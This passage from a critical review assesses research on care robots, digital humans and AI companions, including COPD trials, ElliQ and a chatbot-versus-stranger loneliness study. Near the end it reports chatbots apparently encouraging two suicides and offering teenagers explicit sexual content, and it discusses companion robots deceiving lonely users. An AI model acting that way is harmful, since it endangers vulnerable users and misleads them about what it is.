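The first claim is true of the raw totals. The robot group spent 50 days in hospital and the other group 65, with 15 admissions each. But with a *P* value of .90, chance could easily account for the difference. One patient spent 46 days in hospital, about three times the difference between the groups. The paper's totals for only the patients who completed their treatment are higher, at 55 and 67 days. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, because part of a group cannot spend more days in hospital than the whole group.

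The second claim depends on the same hospital stays. The text of the journal paper does not include the 112 per cent figure, but it reports an estimated net benefit over five years. Hospital care cost an average of NZ$1,599 for patients in the robot group and NZ$3,178 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from a loss of NZ$1,292 to a gain of NZ$4,451. Counting only the patients who completed treatment halves the estimated saving to NZ$789. Broadbent and her colleagues say that readers should treat the cost analysis with caution, as an indication only. The University of Auckland was also cautious in its 2018 release, which mentioned only a "trend" towards lower costs, but that caution was gone by 2020.

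The results do not show that the robots failed to keep people out of hospital, because the trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had based its size on a very large effect from an earlier study of case management, an assumption they later called optimistic, and they describe the trial as a pilot without the power to show effects. However, larger trials of remote care for COPD, without robots, had also found no reduction in admissions.

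### How the trials compare with later evidence

These weaknesses were normal for the field. Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh (2019), in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, found 27 randomised trials with a median of 34 participants, so the COPD trial was fairly large by comparison. Only six of the 27 followed people up after the intervention, and only eight reported that the assessors did not know which treatment each participant had received. No robot in these trials changed what it said in response to a participant's speech, so this evidence is a poor guide to robots that can hold a conversation.

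The question remains unsettled despite more trials. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) gathered 34 randomised trials published from 2015 to 2024, with 2,476 participants, and could pool results from 20 of them. The 34 include none of the three Auckland field trials. The aged-care comparison did not qualify because it was not randomised, but the absence of the Paro and COPD trials is harder to explain, since the search had no date limit. The meta-analysis is therefore a largely separate test of the same idea, mostly in nursing homes and hospitals, with only two trials in the community or at home.

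Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and anxiety in people with dementia, improved significantly. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). Six trials contributed to this result, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. The estimates for depression (0.20) and quality of life (0.15) favoured the robots but were not significant, similar to what the Auckland group had found in much smaller samples.

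Kim and Jeon also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting. For neuropsychiatric symptoms the range was −0.42 to 1.30, so a nursing home that bought a robot could see a large benefit, no effect, or some harm. Kim and Jeon did not publicly register the review in advance, and it is inconsistent about which four trials had a high risk of bias. Still, it is hard to dispute the review's conclusion that the evidence does not yet support the routine use of care robots, and that the best case for them is as an aid to human carers.

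## Reviews, digital humans and public statements on AI companions

### What robots reveal about people

In *Interactions With Robots*, published in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Broadbent (2017) argued that even a robot that does nothing for patients can be useful to psychologists, because people's reactions to humanlike robots show how they judge and treat one another.

Her clearest example is a German experiment. The researchers gave a robot a German name and told some participants that it came from Germany. They gave an identical robot a Turkish name and told the other participants that it came from Turkey. People rated the "German" robot as warmer, better designed and more able to experience the world, and they felt closer to it. Because the robots were identical, these differences must have come from the participants. Some may have believed in German engineering, which would explain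 the higher rating for design but not the one for warmth.

This reasoning only works if people apply the same social rules to machines as to each other. Clifford Nass, a pioneer of the field, argued that they do so without thinking. In one of his experiments, people were in effect polite to a computer, rating its performance more highly when it asked for the rating than when they answered on another computer or on paper.

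Broadbent describes a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock despite its protests, compared with 65% in the original, which used a human actor. She suggests that people may not have believed the robot could feel pain. Experiments with robots are therefore probably a better guide to habits such as stereotyping and politeness than to how people act when someone else may suffer.

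### Eeriness, loneliness and humanlike design

Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970, and Broadbent calls the evidence for it mixed. In some studies, eeriness rises midway through a series of images in which a robot's face gradually becomes human, but in others it doesn't. Researchers have also measured different things, including familiarity, threat and unease, partly because Mori's Japanese term has no exact English equivalent.

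She finds the most support for the explanation that robots seem eerie when conflicting cues violate people's expectations. In one study, a face that mixed real and artificial features was eerier than a face whose features all changed together. In another, 20 people lay in a brain scanner and watched videos of a human, a mechanical-looking robot and an android that looked human but moved like a machine. A brain area involved in perceiving actions responded most to the android. The silver face with empty eyes from Broadbent's own experiment also fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, designers can avoid eeriness by making a robot consistent, without making it more human.

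Broadbent explains anthropomorphism by saying that people make sense of unfamiliar things by comparing them with themselves, because being human is what they know best. Lonely people seem to do this more. In one experiment, lonely participants attributed more human qualities to a humanlike robot than other participants did. Companion robots are intended for lonely people, so the people who stand to gain most from them may also be the most ready to believe that a robot cares about them.

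The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argue, roughly, that a companion robot deceives the person who takes it for a friend, because it can only simulate friendship. In her review, Broadbent responds with evidence that people see some advantages in robots over human doctors, such as perseverance and constant availability. This is not much of a reply, since people can like something that deceives them. She also raises concerns about privacy, hacking and the loss of human contact, and ends by asking, but not answering, how humanlike robots should be. Some years earlier, residents of a retirement village had told her group that a robot needed to look human only if its job required it, for example for video consultations but not for lifting.

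### From robots to digital humans

The 2017 review concluded that people feel closer to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen. Broadbent's group nevertheless began testing digital humans, mainly because they are cheaper and patients can use them on devices they already own. The characters came from Soul Machines, an Auckland company. Broadbent is a former contractor to the firm, and Kate Loveys a former employee.

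For *A Digital Human for Delivering a Remote Loneliness and Stress Intervention*, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) recruited 30 people whose age or health put them at high risk from COVID-19. Participants talked with Bella, a digital human who looked like a young woman of Māori and European descent, for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. Half started immediately and the rest waited a week. Bella taught them about stress and set them three tasks: to contact someone they had lost touch with, to tell someone what they appreciated about them, and to list three things they were grateful for.

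The 24 people who finished used Bella on about six days out of seven, for about 20 minutes a day, which was more than the researchers had asked for. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave Bella an average of 4.1 both for helping with loneliness and for whether they would use it again. Neither loneliness nor stress changed significantly. Loveys and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect such effects and that a week was probably too short. The participants were also not very lonely to begin with, averaging 38 on a scale from 20 to 80.

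Even a fall in loneliness would have been hard to interpret, because two of the three tasks had people talk to other humans. That may be the best part of the design. All 20 people who opened the first task contacted someone. Some participants liked Bella's company, and one compared it to talking to a priest in confession. Another objected, as the Sparrows might have, to Bella's remarks about contacting a friend: "I found it weird that she was pretending to be real."

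Loveys, Antoni and colleagues, again including Broadbent, followed this with another pilot, *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human* (2023). It compared a digital human, remote therapy and a self-guided manual as ways to teach stress management to distressed women.

Coleman, Lynch and eight colleagues, including Broadbent, compared a digital human with a nurse in *“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* (2025). Patients at a hospital in Galway, Ireland, have to attend a teaching session before they start injecting semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. In the study, 27 patients had this session with a digital human on a tablet and 16 had it with a nurse. Afterwards, the digital human's patients had a median score of 10 out of 12 on a knowledge test, compared with 8 for the nurse's patients. But the nurse's patients trusted their teacher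 more, and 94% of them were over 90% satisfied, compared with 44% of the digital human's patients.

The knowledge result is less surprising because the digital human quizzed patients throughout the session, which helps people remember, and the researchers wrote the test themselves. A nurse who quizzed patients in the same way might have done as well. The researchers based the trial's sample size on patients' confidence in injecting themselves, but fewer than half of the patients answered the follow-up questionnaire, so the confidence result is weak evidence.

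The findings on trust were different in *Can AI Deliver Empathetic Medical Consultations*, a master's thesis by Ruby Verma. The University of Auckland's *Participant Information Sheet* lists Verma as the student researcher and Broadbent as her supervisor. Verma (2024) randomly assigned 124 adults to watch one of four short videos in which an actor consulted a doctor about a cold. The doctor was either a human physician or a digital human, and showed either high or low empathy. According to the trial's ANZCTR registration, the digital human would mirror the physician's words and behaviour.

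Viewers rated the high-empathy consultations better on every measure, including trust and competence. The empathetic human scored highest for empathy, but the human and the digital human did not differ significantly on trust, warmth or competence. Viewers may trust more easily when the patient is an actor with a cold than when they are about to inject a drug themselves. Verma concludes that the findings support bringing digital humans into strained health systems, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from people watching someone else's consultation.

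Bella and the Galway digital human followed scripts, and Verma's appeared only in recordings. None of these studies tested a character that could generate its own replies, as chatbots built on large language models do.

### The case for AI companion robots

By 2023 Broadbent thought that such language models could make companion robots much better company. She made the argument in *Science Robotics* with Mark Billinghurst, Samantha Boardman and Murali Doraiswamy, a psychiatrist at Duke University. The University of Auckland's *Could AI-powered 'companion' robots combat loneliness* summarises it. Loneliness may affect up to a third of the world's population, and robots that converse more freely may form stronger bonds with people than earlier ones did. The robots could also imitate the voices of dead relatives. Doraiswamy accepted that a real friend is the best solution, so the case for robots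 rests on people who don't have one.

Broadbent was hopeful about companion robots but wanted limits. She said in Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness* (2023) that designers had to "build in rules to ensure [the robots] are moral and trustworthy". The article called for guidelines on trust, agency, engagement and whether the robots work in real life.

Some of the evidence was weak. In a survey of 307 care providers by the company Sermo, 70% agreed that social robots could relieve isolation and improve patients' mental health, but the survey measured only their expectations, not the robots' effects. Broadbent and Doraiswamy had also both advised Sermo. Early results from Broadbent's laboratory were more interesting because they combined her work on health psychology and robots. Friendly androids seemed to reduce stress and help skin heal after a minor wound.

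Broadbent, Boardman and Doraiswamy had also been developing a questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I), to measure whether a robot was helping someone. They soon had a large group of robot owners to try it on.

### ElliQ and the CoBot-I-7

ElliQ is a small tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics. It looks rather like a lamp, and swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks. Several times a day, without being prompted, it suggests a conversation, a game or some exercise, and it learns which suggestions a person tends to accept. American agencies for older people have given it to their clients free of charge.

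Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, reported on users who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. They answered the CoBot-I-7, a seven-question version of the scale that covers loneliness, health, thinking, mood and quality of life. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied:

| What users reported | Share of the 173 |
|---|---|
| Felt less lonely when the robot was with them | 80% |
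| Quality of life better or very much better | 74% |
| Robot helped them connect to other people | 56% |

These impressive figures show that many older people will live with such a robot for months and speak well of it, a stage many robots never reach. But the study had no control group, so it can't show how lonely the same people would have been without ElliQ, or with a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Demaitre's article in The Robot Report mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none and calls for randomised trials.

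The people who replied to the survey had also used the robot on more days than those who did not, so they probably liked it more. If none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, the share who felt less lonely would fall from 80% of respondents to about half of everyone approached. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and suggest following up with the non-respondents.

A less obvious problem is that ElliQ itself asked the questions. Broadbent had described in her own review how people rate a computer more highly when that computer asks for the rating, and they may well be more polite still to a friendly robot that has shared their home for months. A paper questionnaire would have been a simple precaution.

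Three of the paper's eight authors, Ilan, Chen and Skuler, worked for Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* identifies Dor Skuler as the company's cofounder and chief executive. Three other authors had developed the scale. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), Broadbent described the study as "primarily run by the company itself". She said the next step should be a trial that gave half the participants ElliQ and the other half something else. She said one reason such studies are rare is that academics can't afford to hand out 200 robots.

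Some users found it surprising or annoying when ElliQ prompted them with suggestions. The robot seemed to suit people who lived alone and did not consider themselves socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other research in which people found such prompting intrusive or patronising.

### From promise to concern

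In the 2024 interview, Broadbent was still enthusiastic about language models. She said they let a robot tailor its replies so that people feel it is really listening. Her main reservation was privacy, because a more personal conversation may send more personal data to the company that runs the model.

She sounded more worried a year later, in June 2025, when RNZ interviewed her for an article about people in romantic relationships with chatbots. When she started making robots and digital characters, she said, "I only really saw the good", because she wanted to help people who were ill or isolated. Now she had more concerns and thought advances in AI had increased the risks in the last few years. She described herself as about equally excited and aware of the risks, and compared AI to a hammer, which can build a house or destroy things.

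Broadbent is a little hard on her earlier self, since the 2017 review discusses deception, privacy and the loss of human contact at some length. In that review she was mostly reporting other people's worries, which she had come to share by 2025. The technology had also changed. People are unlikely to give up their friends for a robot seal, but a chatbot can hold a conversation for hours and profess love.

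Broadbent told RNZ that she wanted better regulation, though the article gives no details. In the same article, Nikki Denholm, a sexual safety advocate, said that many free chatbots offer teenagers explicit sexual content with no notion of consent. The philosopher Dan Weijers mentioned two suicides in which a chatbot had seemed to encourage the user, but also a study in which 3% of about a thousand students said an AI companion had kept them from harming themselves.

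Broadbent continues to study the subject despite her worries, and her present fellowship in Zurich is about social connections with AI agents. But she told RNZ that people gain more from real relationships than from virtual ones, particularly in their physical health. Unlike a chatbot, a friend can meet someone in the park, which gives them a walk and a change of scene, or bring them dinner when they are ill.

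### A stranger or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared human company with a chatbot's in an experiment published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* and described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student they did not know. Another chatted with Sam, an AI chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

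Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The students with a human partner were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended.

This supports Broadbent's view that human company does more good, at least for loneliness, but not her explanation of it. The texting partners didn't bring the students dinner or take them for walks; like the chatbot, they communicated only by text. Li suggests that the students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, and they did respond more warmly to a person than to Sam. Similarly, the 2017 review describes robot pets designed to depend on their owners so that the owners feel responsible for them. The experiment did not test Broadbent's claim about physical health.

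The Sam study also shows why the lack of a control group matters so much for ElliQ. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if asked straight after they talk to an AI. The ElliQ survey asked whether people felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Sam's users might well have said yes to a similar question, even though two weeks of chatting with Sam had not made them less lonely.

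However, many of ElliQ's users, unlike students, are not surrounded by potential friends. Dunn said that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults. A little controlled evidence supports this. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot improved more in loneliness and depression than a control group. Other robot studies in the review found no significant effect.
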